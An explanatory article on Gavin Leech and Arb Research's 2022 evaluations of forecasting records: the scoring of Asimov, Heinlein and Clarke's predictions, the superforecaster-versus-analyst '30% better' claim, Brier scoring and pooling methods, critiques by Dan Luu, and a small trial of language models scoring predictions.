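# Gavin Leech and Arb Research's evaluations of forecasting track records

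## Who Gavin Leech and Arb Research are, and how a forecasting record is judged

Gavin Leech is an AI researcher and a co-founder of Arb Research, a consultancy that works on scientific and forecasting questions for clients. In 2022 Arb published two studies of how well people have predicted the future. One examines the predictions of three science fiction writers, and the other compares skilled generalist forecasters with professional experts. Both are relevant to how much a person's past predictions should affect trust in their next one.

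According to Leech's CV, Arb dates from 2021 and its clients include Schmidt Futures, the Institute for Progress and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Arb has worked on questions ranging from where to run a vaccine trial to whether elite education helps students. Leech has a PhD in artificial intelligence from Bristol, though a short Foresight Institute biography lists its "actual topics" as epidemiology, metascience (the study of how science works) and machine learning. He posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as "technicalities". On his personal blog, *argmin gravitas*, he gives posts a score for how confident he is in their claims, and keeps a page of his predictions.

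He has also co-written a yearly review of AI safety research since 2023, and he worked on *The Scaling Era* (Stripe Press, 2025), a book of interviews that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel conducted with AI researchers and company founders such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic. *Between Hype and History*, a review of the book in American Affairs, credits it to Patel "with Gavin Leech".

Leech wrote both 2022 studies with Misha Yagudin, who started the forecasting group Samotsvety with Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland, according to the EA Forum's *Samotsvety Forecasting*. Leech and Yagudin were therefore assessing an activity they practise themselves. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, published in March 2022 and funded by Open Philanthropy, reviews every study Arb could find on whether skilled generalists out-predict specialists. For the other study, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive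 of Open Philanthropy, asked Arb to score the nonfiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Robert Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech summed up their results as not great but not terrible.

### The steps of judging a record

Judging a forecasting record starts with choosing whose predictions to score, and the typical error is to choose people who are famous for having been right. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, looked for usable evidence on forecasts of ten years or more in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). He found that most arguments on the subject were anecdotal, with believers listing old forecasts that look prescient and sceptics listing ones that failed badly. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky tried to avoid both kinds of cherry-picking by choosing the "Big Three" of science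 fiction, a ready-made group famous for their stories. He glanced at a few of their predictions beforehand to check that they were relevant, but says he did not try other authors and discard them. This assurance matters because he had publicly argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and a poor record among past futurists would have counted against that argument.

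The next step is to collect the predictions, including the misses. Arb searched the writers' books, essays and interviews in bulk. A common mistake is to use only the lines that people still quote, which are not a representative sample. Arb could obtain only about a third of the writers' nonfiction, but this biases the results only if that third aged better or worse than the rest.

The evaluator then has to decide which statements count as predictions, and can go wrong by including some so vague that nearly any outcome would fit. Muehlhauser contrasts a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check, with a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The early internet arguably qualifies if "wide access" means thousands of people, but the forecast is decades off if it means billions.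 An evaluator who already knows what happened can pick the reading that gives the verdict they prefer.

People who resolve predictions, deciding whether each came true, came false or cannot be judged, are tempted to settle doubtful cases in the direction they hope for. Even precisely worded predictions can be doubtful. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000, but the researchers Muehlhauser commissioned to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. Compound predictions are also hard to resolve, because one judge will accept a mostly correct paragraph that another will reject for a single wrong clause. The best protection is to publish every decision, as Arb did. It also offered readers five dollars for each spreadsheet cell it changed because of their corrections.

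Some predictions are much easier than others, and the error at this point is to give the obvious ones full credit. Anyone can build a fine record out of forecasts like "world population will exceed five billion in ten years". Karnofsky mentions two earlier studies of futurists with overall accuracy rates of 76% and 37%, and observes that the figures mean little without a feel for how challenging the predictions were. Arb's answer was a difficulty rating from 1 to 5:

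- 1: already generally known
- 2: the consensus among experts
- 3: speculative, but in line with the trend
- 4: ahead of the trend, or oddly detailed
- 5: prescient, with no trend to go on

The scale is sensible but hard to apply fairly. A rater in 2022 knows which technologies arrived, and a prediction that came true can look more obvious than it did in 1964.

Last, a forecasting record can only be judged good or bad by comparison with something else. Muehlhauser suggests a poll of educated people from the time of the forecast, or a straight line drawn through the earlier data. When a question has a fixed list of answers, random guessing can be the comparison. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, in his studies of political experts, compared them with a "dart-throwing chimp" that gets a two-way question right half the time and a three-way question a third of the time. Free-form predictions about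 future technology have no such list, and Karnofsky concedes that he had no clear numerical benchmark for the science fiction writers, so the reader has to look at the predictions and make a judgment call.

### Hit rate, calibration and the Brier score

The simplest summary of a record is the hit rate, the number of correct predictions divided by the number judged either correct or incorrect. This rate depends on how the judge treats near misses. Suppose a writer made 25 predictions, of which 10 came true, 10 failed and 5 were near misses. The hit rate is 50% if the judge leaves out the near misses, 40% if they count as failures, and 60% if they count as successes.

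A hit rate also ignores confidence. Someone who is right half the time has done well if they claimed even odds and badly if they claimed to be 90% sure. Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration is useful but easy to achieve. Someone who gives heads a 50% chance on every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone predict the tosses.

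The Brier score rewards calibration and informativeness together. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, and a 95% forecast scores 0.0025. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.49 and 0.9025, so the extra confidence worsens the score by much more than it would have improved it had the event happened.

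That asymmetry keeps people honest. If an event really has probability *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

and the lowest value comes from saying *q* = *p*. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. On events with a true 70% chance, the forecaster who says 70% averages 0.21, while the one who says 95% averages about 0.27, worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by saying 50% every time.

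The same formula shows why scores on different questions are not comparable. The term *p*(1 − *p*) depends only on the question, so skill can't reduce it. A perfect forecaster averages 0.21 on questions where the true probability is 70%, but under 0.05 where it is 95%. Muehlhauser notes that sports and weather forecasters may score better than people forecasting rare disasters simply because their subject is easier.

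Some studies use a two-sided version, which adds the squared error on "no" to the squared error on "yes" and so doubles every score. *Compromising improves forecasting* (Ferreiro, Deroy and Bahrami, 2023) gives the example of a 70% forecast of rain on a day when it rains, which scores 0.09 for the 70% on rain plus 0.09 for the 30% on no rain, or 0.18 in total. On this scale the worst possible score is 2, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.5. Scores from two papers are directly comparable only if both use the same version.

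### The Good Judgment Project and superforecasters

Most of what researchers know about skilled forecasters comes from one forecasting tournament, run from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research arm of the US intelligence community. Five university groups competed for the best Brier score on short-range geopolitical questions, such as whether Joseph Kabila would still be president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo at the end of January 2012.

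The Good Judgment Project, whose members included Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won in all four years. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) describes how it won. The project recruited volunteers from around the world, tested their reasoning and political knowledge, and randomly assigned them to different conditions. Online training in probability improved accuracy by 6% to 11% a year, and people in teams of roughly 10 to 15 did better than people working alone.

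Each year the project also called its most accurate 2% of forecasters superforecasters and put them together in elite teams. The term now also covers forecasters whom others later chose in a similar way. Any group of top scorers includes some people who were lucky, and their luck should fade the following year. Under Arb's expert comparison, Yagudin quoted an earlier paper by Mellers and others, which reported that the superforecasters instead became more accurate. This is evidence that skill accounted for at least part of their success. Leech's CV describes his own forecasting as "above superforecaster level" but gives no score beside the claim.

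Most of the tournament's forecasts were for events one to six months ahead, as Muehlhauser points out, so its results provide little evidence about predictions over decades. The results may also not apply to the general public. The volunteers were generalists in the sense that they answered questions on every subject, but they were unusually well educated. Among the 3,067 team members whose forecasts Ferreiro and colleagues later reanalysed, half had a master's or professional degree and 11% had a doctorate.

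### How many forecasts become one

The winning forecast in a tournament usually comes from a prediction pool, a set of individual forecasters' probabilities combined by a formula. The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of forecasters.

The obvious way to start combining forecasts is a plain average. In Ferreiro and colleagues' data, which cover 88 teams and 382 questions, the average of a team's forecasts had a lower error than its individual members at every stage before the deadline. Part of this gain is arithmetic, because with a squared penalty the average can never do worse than its members do on average. For example, if two forecasters say 60% and 90% and the event happens, they score 0.16 and 0.01, a mean of 0.085, while their average forecast of 75% scores 0.0625. If the event does not happen, the average forecast still beats the mean of their scores by the same 0.0225.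 The data can therefore only show how large the gain is, and a contest between a pooled crowd and single experts gives the crowd an advantage that does not depend on skill.

A weighted pool counts some forecasts more than others. The Good Judgment Project gave extra weight to forecasters with better records and to recent forecasts, on the theory that people who update have fresher information.

It then extremized the result, pushing the combined figure away from 50% and towards 0% or 100%. Mellers and colleagues give the example of a weighted average of 70% that becomes 90%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) justifies this with the example of a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at first. An expert who has seen one toss land heads should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. Suppose two experts each say 2/3. If they watched the same toss, the right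 combined answer is 2/3. If they watched different tosses, there have been two heads, and the right answer is 3/4. The average is still 2/3, because averaging treats separate pieces of evidence as one. Extremizing corrects this by raising the odds to a power greater than one. Here, a power of about 1.6 turns odds of 2 to 1 into 3 to 1.

How much to extremize therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. The project's large crowds of independent forecasters needed heavy extremizing, and its ordinary teams needed less. Superforecaster teams, who shared what they knew, often needed "very little or no extremizing", according to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015). Mellers and colleagues warn that too much extremizing can be harmful for rare, extreme events, where an uneventful historical record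 is misleading.

A prediction market does not use the formula. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents implies a 60% chance. Anyone who thinks the true chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, which raises the price. Economists have often preferred markets for this reason, but the Good Judgment Project ran both markets and polls, and its best polls, when combined by its best algorithms, were often at least as accurate as its markets.

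## Scoring the predictions of Asimov, Heinlein and Clarke

Karnofsky commissioned the study to answer a challenge from the economist Tyler Cowen. The argument that this could be the most important century depends on claims about the distant future, and Cowen asked how good past thinkers had been at such claims, leaving aside those "who are famous because they got some big things right". Karnofsky therefore wanted people who had thought reasonably hard about subjects resembling advances in AI but were not famous for their accuracy. Asimov, Heinlein and Clarke fitted because they wrote a great deal about future technology but were famous for their fiction, which Arb did not score.

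This choice may not remove selection entirely. When Karnofsky posted his results on the forum LessWrong, a commenter called Chris-Lons suggested that science fiction writers become classics decades after they publish, and that those whose imagined futures look ridiculous by then may never do so. Another commenter, Bezzi, pointed out that Asimov was a well-known futurologist, not just a clever person who made some predictions. Both objections imply that the three writers were better forecasters than is typical. But any such selection must be weak, since Heinlein became a classic despite his poor record.

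### How Arb built the data set

Arb collected 475 files of the writers' nonfiction and searched them for predictions, both by hand and by pattern-matching for typical phrasings. Jonny Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, estimates that the whole project took around eight person-weeks, including five spent collecting data. Contractors helped score the hundreds of predictions Arb found.

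The scorers gave each prediction a correctness score of 2 if it was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was unambiguously wrong. They also noted how close it was to pure technology. Some predictions were about what technology would be able to do, some about how it would interact with the economy, and some about technology and culture. Karnofsky considered the purely technological ones most relevant to AI and the cultural ones least relevant. Arb dropped predictions that had nothing to do with technology and rated the rest on its five-point difficulty scale.

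Most of the predictions had no date. Arb generally gave these the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. If those predictions were for 40 years ahead on average, Arb would treat an undated claim from 1950 as a claim about 1990. Arb needed some rule like this, because a prediction without a deadline could always still come true. But the writers never agreed to these deadlines, so some predictions may count as misses only because of the date Arb assigned.

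Dates inferred from context can also be wrong. Liam Donovan, a reader of Karnofsky's post, asked why Asimov had predicted in 1990 that people would build permanent space cities within ten years, which seemed much wilder than his other predictions. Leech checked and found that most of the book was about the year 2000, but that the most precise date in this passage was the year 3000. He moved the prediction to the unresolved list and offered Donovan $10 under Arb's bounty for errors.

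Arb did not try to estimate how confident the writers were. Karnofsky was more interested in whether people can make non-obvious predictions that come true than in whether they know how uncertain they are, and he suspected that writers of the period had little encouragement to express doubt. As a result, the study can only produce hit rates for the three writers, not Brier scores or measures of calibration.

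In 1964, for example, Asimov predicted that by 2014 "only unmanned ships will have landed on Mars", though a crewed expedition would be in preparation. Arb scored this as correct. Asimov also predicted that ground travel would by then "increasingly take to the air a foot or two off the ground", which was wrong.

Heinlein is harder to score as a single forecaster because he sometimes predicted both sides of a question, which guarantees one hit and one miss. In one place he expected people to still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another he wrote that "Cancer, the common cold, and tooth decay will all be conquered."

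### The counts, with near misses left out and put back

Karnofsky's main table covers predictions for at least 30 years ahead, including those whose dates Arb filled in. He left ambiguous predictions and near misses out of the hit rate. The last column here counts them as misses.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate, third group left out | Hit rate, third group as misses |
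|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov loses the most under the stricter rule, because 21% of his predictions fall into the third group, compared with 15% of Clarke's and 10% of Heinlein's. Neither column is quite right, because this group combines near misses with predictions too ambiguous to judge. There is a good case for counting near misses as failures, since they did fail, but ambiguous predictions should not count either way. Arb gave both kinds a score of 1, so the counts do not show how many there are of each. Treating each kind properly would put Asimov somewhere between 35% and 44%.

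Karnofsky also looked separately at predictions purely about technology, predictions with a difficulty of 4 or 5, and predictions that met both conditions and had a definite date. The counts below are again for predictions that were correct, incorrect, and ambiguous or near misses, and the percentages leave out the last category.

| Group | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology only | 11, 4, 8 (73%) | 85, 82, 29 (51%) | 14, 20, 6 (41%) |
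| Difficult | 10, 11, 7 (48%) | 14, 10, 4 (58%) | 1, 16, 1 (6%) |
| Difficult, technology, dated | 5, 1, 4 (83%) | 6, 5, 2 (55%) | 0, 1, 1 (0%) |

Asimov's 83% is one of the least reliable figures here because it comes from only six resolved predictions. It falls to 50% if the four ambiguous predictions and near misses count against him. Heinlein's 0% comes from a single failed prediction. His 6% on difficult predictions is more informative, because one hit and 16 clear misses are hard to attribute to bad luck.

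The difficulty ratings are debatable. In 1964 Clarke predicted that communications satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were, and do business from Tahiti or Bali as easily as from London, perhaps within 50 years. This prediction was in the strictest group when Karnofsky drafted his post, but Arb then lowered its difficulty to 3, which removed it from the group. Karnofsky disagreed, and thought it more impressive than any of the Clarke predictions that remained.

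Arb also published its own figures for what it called strict tech accuracy: 57% for Asimov, 48% for Clarke and 36% for Heinlein. Karnofsky's technology figures were higher, at 73%, 51% and 41%. Near misses alone cannot explain the gap, since counting all of them as failures in Karnofsky's data gives 48%, 43% and 35%, which are lower than Arb's figures. Arb and Karnofsky were probably counting different sets of predictions. Karnofsky ignored the few that looked less than 30 years ahead, and Arb kept changing scores as corrections came in. Asimov has only 15 resolved technology predictions in Karnofsky's table, so one more hit and five more misses would lower his score from 73% to 57%.

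### Arguments over individual verdicts

The bounty led readers to check the spreadsheet, and some of the resulting arguments were about the meaning of a prediction Heinlein made in 1949. He wrote that space travel was "breathing down our necks" and would arrive in much less than 50 years, which Arb scored as wrong. Under Karnofsky's post, a commenter called simon objected that Sputnik went up only eight years later. Leech replied that Heinlein had meant mass space travel, and quoted the lines leading up to the prediction, in which a couple discuss visiting frail Aunt Jane on the Moon. After finding a copy of the book, simon agreed that the context favoured this reading.

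simon was more successful with Heinlein's prediction that a continent-wide radar net, run by an electronic "brain", would control all aircraft. Arb had scored it as right, apparently because of autopilot and a US Air Force command aircraft, but neither amounts to a central computer flying every plane. Leech admitted the error. Arb had noticed it earlier and corrected the wrong version of the data. He changed the score to ambiguous, while simon thought it a complete miss.

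Leech and simon never agreed about Heinlein's line that interplanetary travel was waiting at the front door, "C.O.D.", or cash on delivery. Leech took this to mean travel so cheap and ordinary that a consumer could order it, which has not happened. simon took it to mean that the technology would be ready once somebody was willing to pay for it. On that reading the prediction could be correct, but simon noted that Heinlein added in 1965 that "now we are paying for it", and people have still not travelled to another planet.

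These disputes make little difference to the overall rates. Moving one of Heinlein's hits into the ambiguous group lowers his hit rate from 19 out of 60 (32%) to 18 out of 59 (31%). A single change could matter much more among his difficult predictions, where he has only one hit.

Hindsight can also make a scorer too harsh. Leech wrote that he had often smirked at a claim and then realised it had come true under another name. He attributed this to an "aura of preposterousness" around the 1950s. People stop noticing a technology once it is everywhere, so an old description of it in unfamiliar words can sound like a failed prediction. One prediction he said had made him laugh, Asimov's about Mars, is among the best in the collection.

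### Is the record "fine"?

Karnofsky thought Asimov's record was impressive, Clarke's was solid but hard to judge, and Heinlein's looked unserious. He thought the writers together might be "mediocre" but not "hopeless", and he called their overall record "fine". Leech (2022) was slightly more tentative in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance report*, writing, "Maybe doing futurism works fine."

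Karnofsky preferred Asimov to Clarke after reading their predictions, although Clarke had the higher hit rate both overall and on the difficult predictions. Many of Clarke's hits were predictions that progress would be unexciting. In 1950, for example, he predicted that the first rockets to explore the planets would carry no crew and not attempt to land. Other hits were about technical details of rocketry and were hard to score. This is a reasonable way to judge, but as Karnofsky acknowledged, another reader could reach a different conclusion.

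Karnofsky saw a similar pattern in *The Year 2000*, a well-known book of professional futurism by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. A 2002 paper judged about 45% of its forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser concluded that Kahn and Wiener had been grossly overconfident, because he interpreted them as claiming 90% to 95% confidence. Karnofsky agreed that past futurists were often overconfident but thought overconfident forecasters could still say something useful. In his view, someone who gets 45% of interesting predictions right is worth listening to if the listener ignores how sure they sound.

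He argued from this that forecasts of transformative AI deserve at least as much attention. The science fiction writers gave no probabilities and little reasoning, whereas the AI forecasts drew on surveys of hundreds of researchers and reports that took thousands of hours, and most of their authors had trained themselves in calibration. Even if this work made the forecasts no more accurate, he thought a 50% hit rate on hard questions would be enough to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

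Some readers doubted that the comparison worked. Under the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post, johnswentworth guessed that the AI forecasts would do somewhat worse than the three writers, because people who write for research institutions try to look respectable as well as to be accurate. Leech answered that this bias seemed fairly small in Open Philanthropy's work, and that the writers were themselves heavily biased towards being entertaining. Another commenter, RationalActor, argued that predictions of digital people, or of AI that outdoes human scientists, are far more dramatic than anything in Karnofsky's examples. Even if forecasters take extra care over these predictions, success at predicting phones with screens is weak evidence about such claims.

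### Dan Luu's stricter grading

The software engineer Dan Luu, whose analysis Spicer cites as part of the debate over such scores, took a much less favourable view of futurists. Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written, giving no credit for being roughly right. Several were too vague or looked too far ahead to score. Among the rest, Patrick Dixon got 10% for his 1998 book *Futurewise*, and the physicist Michio Kaku got 3% for the part of his 1997 book *Visions* that Luu read.

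The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7%, with four correct out of 59. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had credited him with 86%, and Luu graded the same list that Diamandis had cited. The gap depends mainly on how much each judge is willing to round up, since disagreement about the facts can hardly account for a difference that large. Luu also noted that Kurzweil's few correct predictions were mostly safe ones, such as widespread use of cochlear implants by 2019. His bold predictions failed, including a 2001 claim that within ten years human lifespans would be growing by more than a year every year. Luu therefore rejected the defence that 7% is respectable for someone who makes bold predictions.

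Karnofsky had rated Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine", relying on two assessments by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who had recruited volunteers to rate the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. The volunteers gave about as many true as false verdicts on the predictions for 2009. On those for 2019, 52% of verdicts were "false", and false or weakly false verdicts outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. Luu objected that these figures added up individual votes, although the volunteers had chosen which predictions to rate, so some predictions counted more than others. When Luu averaged the votes on each 2019 prediction, only 3 of the 105 (about 3%) came out as true, compared with 12% of the individual votes.

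Luu is right about the uneven voting, but averaging is also biased, because a prediction only averages out as "true" or "false" if nearly everybody agrees. By Luu's method, 32 of the 105 predictions (30%) come out as "false", whereas 52% of individual votes were "false". Both methods show far more misses than hits for 2019, though by different margins.

Luu made three objections to the Big Three study. The first was that Karnofsky should not have left out near misses, because a near miss is still a miss. The second was that some items Arb had scored as unambiguously right were not predictions. One of these items was a string of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting. Another said that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest", which is true whatever happens. Third, Luu would not have scored forecasts that an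 existing trend would become somewhat more important, such as one that the consequences of pollution would grow more apparent.

Luu's remaining objection was to how Karnofsky used the results. Arb itself had warned that the predictions were usually very vague, and that almost none included a year, a technology and a measurable threshold. Vague predictions are easier to get right, so a 45% hit rate on them doesn't show that precise forecasts with dates and probabilities are reliable. This seems to be Luu's strongest point, because it would still apply if all of Arb's scores were correct.

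Luu also doubted that the newer methods made up the difference. In one of the AI forecasts that Karnofsky relied on, the probability of transformative AI ranged from 34% if computing stopped getting cheaper after 2025 to 88% if it became free. Luu said the crucial estimate of future hardware prices came from someone without deep expertise in semiconductors. Stating a probability helps when it expresses real knowledge of a subject, but Luu thought that here it made a guess look more rigorous than it was.

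Despite these criticisms, Luu credited Arb with checking the scorers' work and offering a bounty for errors, which Armstrong had not done. Luu also accepted that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein still scored significantly higher than the futurists on Wikipedia's list when near misses were counted as failures. Luu would have thrown out or reversed many of Arb's hits, so the comparison is not exact. But bringing Asimov and Clarke down to Dixon's 10% would mean throwing out about 18 of Asimov's 23 hits and about 107 of Clarke's 129. A few bad examples do not establish a problem on that scale, though only a full regrading could rule it out.

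Luu did find some people with better records, including Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s and the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his nine predictions from 2004 right. Luu attributed their better records to deep knowledge of the subjects they wrote about, but had picked them from memory and admitted that this could introduce considerable bias. Karnofsky had tried to avoid this problem by choosing a ready-made group.

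### Attempts to automate the scoring

Few people will spend eight weeks scoring old predictions, so the method would be more useful if software could do part of the work. Spicer, then at the forecasting organisation Sage, tried this with GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models from 2024 that newer models have since surpassed. He gave them one article Asimov wrote for the Toronto Star and asked them to extract its predictions about technology, then score them from 0 to 2 as Arb had done.

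Arb had found 14 predictions in the article. In a run that Spicer considered representative, the software matched 10 of them and gave 7 of those the same score as Arb did. Two of the four missing predictions were about birth rates and population policy, which the model may not have counted as technology. The other two were about a space station and a return to the Moon, and Spicer suspected that the model had merged them with similar predictions.

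The trial is too small to establish how reliable the method is, since seven matches out of ten are compatible with a true rate of agreement from about 40% to 90%. The agreement is also partly due to Spicer adjusting his instructions several times to bring the models' scores, which tended to be harsher, closer to Arb's. The number of predictions found in the same article varied from 6 to 17 with GPT-4o and from 12 to 17 with o1. Spicer did not attempt the difficulty ratings, which he expected to be trickier, or the collection of texts, which had taken Arb most of its time.

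He later asked for suggestions in a forum post, *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see*. Its list included the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, as well as John von Neumann and Napoleon. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* applies Arb's scales to more recent predictions, from an essay in which the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described the coming years of AI development. The evaluator found the predictions "generally very impressive", but spent only about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. Eli Lifland of Samotsvety looked at the scores but did not check them all carefully or endorse every one.

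*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to write and resolve large numbers of forecasting questions on varied subjects. Earlier systems mostly used regular data such as weather reports and stock prices. A system that writes its own questions can make them precise from the start, whereas Arb had to score predictions as Heinlein wrote them in 1949. Automation could speed up that scoring, but it would still require deciding what he meant by terms such as "C.O.D."

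## Do skilled forecasters beat domain experts?

In their other 2022 study, Leech and Yagudin examined the popular belief that skilled generalists predict events better than people with professional knowledge of the subject. A stronger version is that these generalists beat even intelligence analysts who can read classified information. Stephen Clare, who commented on the study, thought the belief had become "too much of a community shibboleth".

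Leech and Yagudin split it into several claims, which the evidence supports to very different degrees.

| Claim | Their view in March 2022 |
|---|---|
| Forecasters beat the public | True (99% confident) |
| Forecasters beat simple statistical models | True (95% confident) |
| Forecasters beat experts who have classified information | The famous 30% figure does not show this (85% confident) |
| A plain average of forecasters beats experts | In the main study, the average did worse than the analysts |
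| Forecasters combined by a formula beat experts | One unpublished study found an edge of about 3% |

They called the first claim almost trivial, because people who choose to forecast follow current affairs more closely than most and would do better through effort alone.

The review took 2.1 person-weeks, about a quarter of the time Arb spent evaluating the science fiction writers. Leech and Yagudin started from a short list of known research, including a disease-forecasting project by the company Hypermind and Johns Hopkins University. They then searched Google Scholar for terms such as "superforecasters" and "wisdom of crowds", followed up references, and looked for research on niche prediction markets and on subjects that people often predict, such as elections, sport and the Oscars.

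Leech and Yagudin found surprisingly few studies that compared generalists with experts, and most of these had serious weaknesses. One studied FantasySCOTUS, a game in which players predict US Supreme Court decisions. A player who always predicted that the court would reverse the lower court would have been right in about 80% of cases in the relevant term, and Leech and Yagudin could not tell how the actual players compared with that. Another study included the betting site Intrade, whose scores were so good that, if its prices were well calibrated, a typical price must have been below 4% or above 96%. They suspected that the questions were unusually easy or that Intrade had been lucky.

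### The "30% better" claim

The best-known evidence against experts comes from a November 2013 Washington Post column by David Ignatius. Citing a participant in the Good Judgment Project, he wrote that the top forecasters had done "about 30 percent better" than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepted communications. People who repeat the claim often cite an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and others.

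Goldstein's team compared forecasts on 139 geopolitical questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The analysts' forecasts came from the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where they traded points instead of money on a classified network. The market received about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people before its funding ended in 2020 (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*). On the 139 questions, its average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.23. The Good Judgment Project's best method scored 0.15, about 35% lower.

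But that method was a carefully tuned prediction pool. It extremized forecasts from the project's polls and weighted them by people's track records, expertise and psychological test results. The analysts' forecasts weren't weighted or extremized in this way. Goldstein's team also chose this pool after seeing the results, which tends to make the winner look better than it is. That choice probably explains little of the gap, since they reported that several of the project's other methods were within 2% of the pool.

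The project's other results suggest that the method of combining forecasts matters more. Its own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and the plain average of its forecasts did notably worse. Forecasters from roughly the same population therefore beat, matched or lost to the analysts depending on how the researchers combined the forecasts. Leech and Yagudin later wrote in *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), an article for Arb's client the Institute for Progress, that a fair comparison gave the amateurs a 10% advantage, which was not statistically significant.

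A statement from the project itself also supports this. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes the project as saying that it beat the analysts' market by 25% or 30%. Superforecasters beat the project's own market by about the same margin, so if both margins are right, the two markets were about equally accurate.

The scoring may also have favoured the project's polls. Goldstein's team averaged each question's daily Brier scores over the days it stayed open. On a question about whether an event will happen within 100 days, the first day's forecast makes up a tenth of the score if the event happens on day 10, but only a hundredth if it never happens. Forecasters can therefore improve their expected score by stating a higher probability than they believe. The project rewarded its poll forecasters by this score, while both markets used a different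 rule. Leech and Yagudin noted the problem but did not estimate its size.

This doesn't prove that the analysts would have caught up if their forecasts had been pooled in the same way. Tim Oliver, a commenter on Leech and Yagudin's post, pointed out that Goldstein's team had suggested other explanations. The project paid its volunteers $150 in gift cards for a year's work, and the analysts may have trusted secret information too much. Yagudin agreed that the research could show only that the method was "likely partly" responsible. To settle the question, researchers would need to run the same kind of poll among the analysts.

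### The correction

Oliver also found a mistake in the post. Leech and Yagudin had written that superforecasters outperformed the intelligence community in Goldstein's study, but the winning pool used forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and only a few dozen superforecasters.

Yagudin at first defended the wording. He quoted a 2017 paper by Mellers and other project members that described Goldstein's result as a win for superforecasters, and said they were more authoritative on it than he was. He also argued that a pool that weighted people by past performance had to be at least as good as superforecasters "by construction". This second argument is wrong because a pool can give more weight to good forecasters and still be less accurate than one restricted to the very best. The pool's accuracy also would not show whose forecasts went into it.

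On 8 March, two days after publication, Leech and Yagudin emailed Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, and changed "superforecasters" to "the Good Judgment Project's best-performing aggregation method". On 14 March Yagudin reported that the company had confirmed Oliver's point. He and Leech had repeated part of the popular misconception they were correcting. Yagudin called the sources he had quoted misleading and said he and Leech knew of no research that compared superforecasters with the analysts' market.

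The origin of the 30% figure is still unclear. Christian Ruhl, who had co-written a white paper on geopolitical forecasting, said that someone had leaked information about the tournament to Ignatius. But when Ignatius published his column in November 2013, fewer than 20% of the 139 questions in Goldstein's study had closed, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two Good Judgment executives who replied to Arb a few weeks after the post. They suggested that Ignatius might have seen the previous year's results, but did not know.

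Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler admitted that their company's website had added to the confusion, and offered an indirect comparison. In the year after Goldstein's study, the project ran a prediction market for superforecasters only, and found no significant difference in accuracy between this market and the tuned pool. The same pooling method had beaten the analysts' market by 34.7% the year before, so a superforecaster market might have beaten the analysts' market by a similar margin.

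This is better evidence for superforecasters than the original claim, because it compares a market with a market. But it relies on different questions from different years, and a difference that is not statistically significant could still be fairly large. It also compares the top 2% of one group with a much less selected group of analysts. The fairest comparison would be with the analysts who have the best forecasting records, but Good Judgment has no data on how individual analysts did.

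Good Judgment also said that the project had been 35% to 72% more accurate than the four other research teams in the tournament. Its lead over the analysts was therefore at the bottom of that range. This suggests that the project's methods were unusually good, and gives little reason to think the analysts were especially poor forecasters.

### Were the analysts experts?

Ruhl doubted that the analysts' market could show much about experts. The tournament covered many subjects, while intelligence analysts tend to specialise, so a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Analysts could choose their questions and might have stuck to what they knew, but they might also have treated the market as a game or a break from their usual work. Leech replied that he and Yagudin did not consider Goldstein's study much evidence against forecasters. He said they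 were "just resetting the table", because other people had used the study as strong evidence in forecasters' favour.

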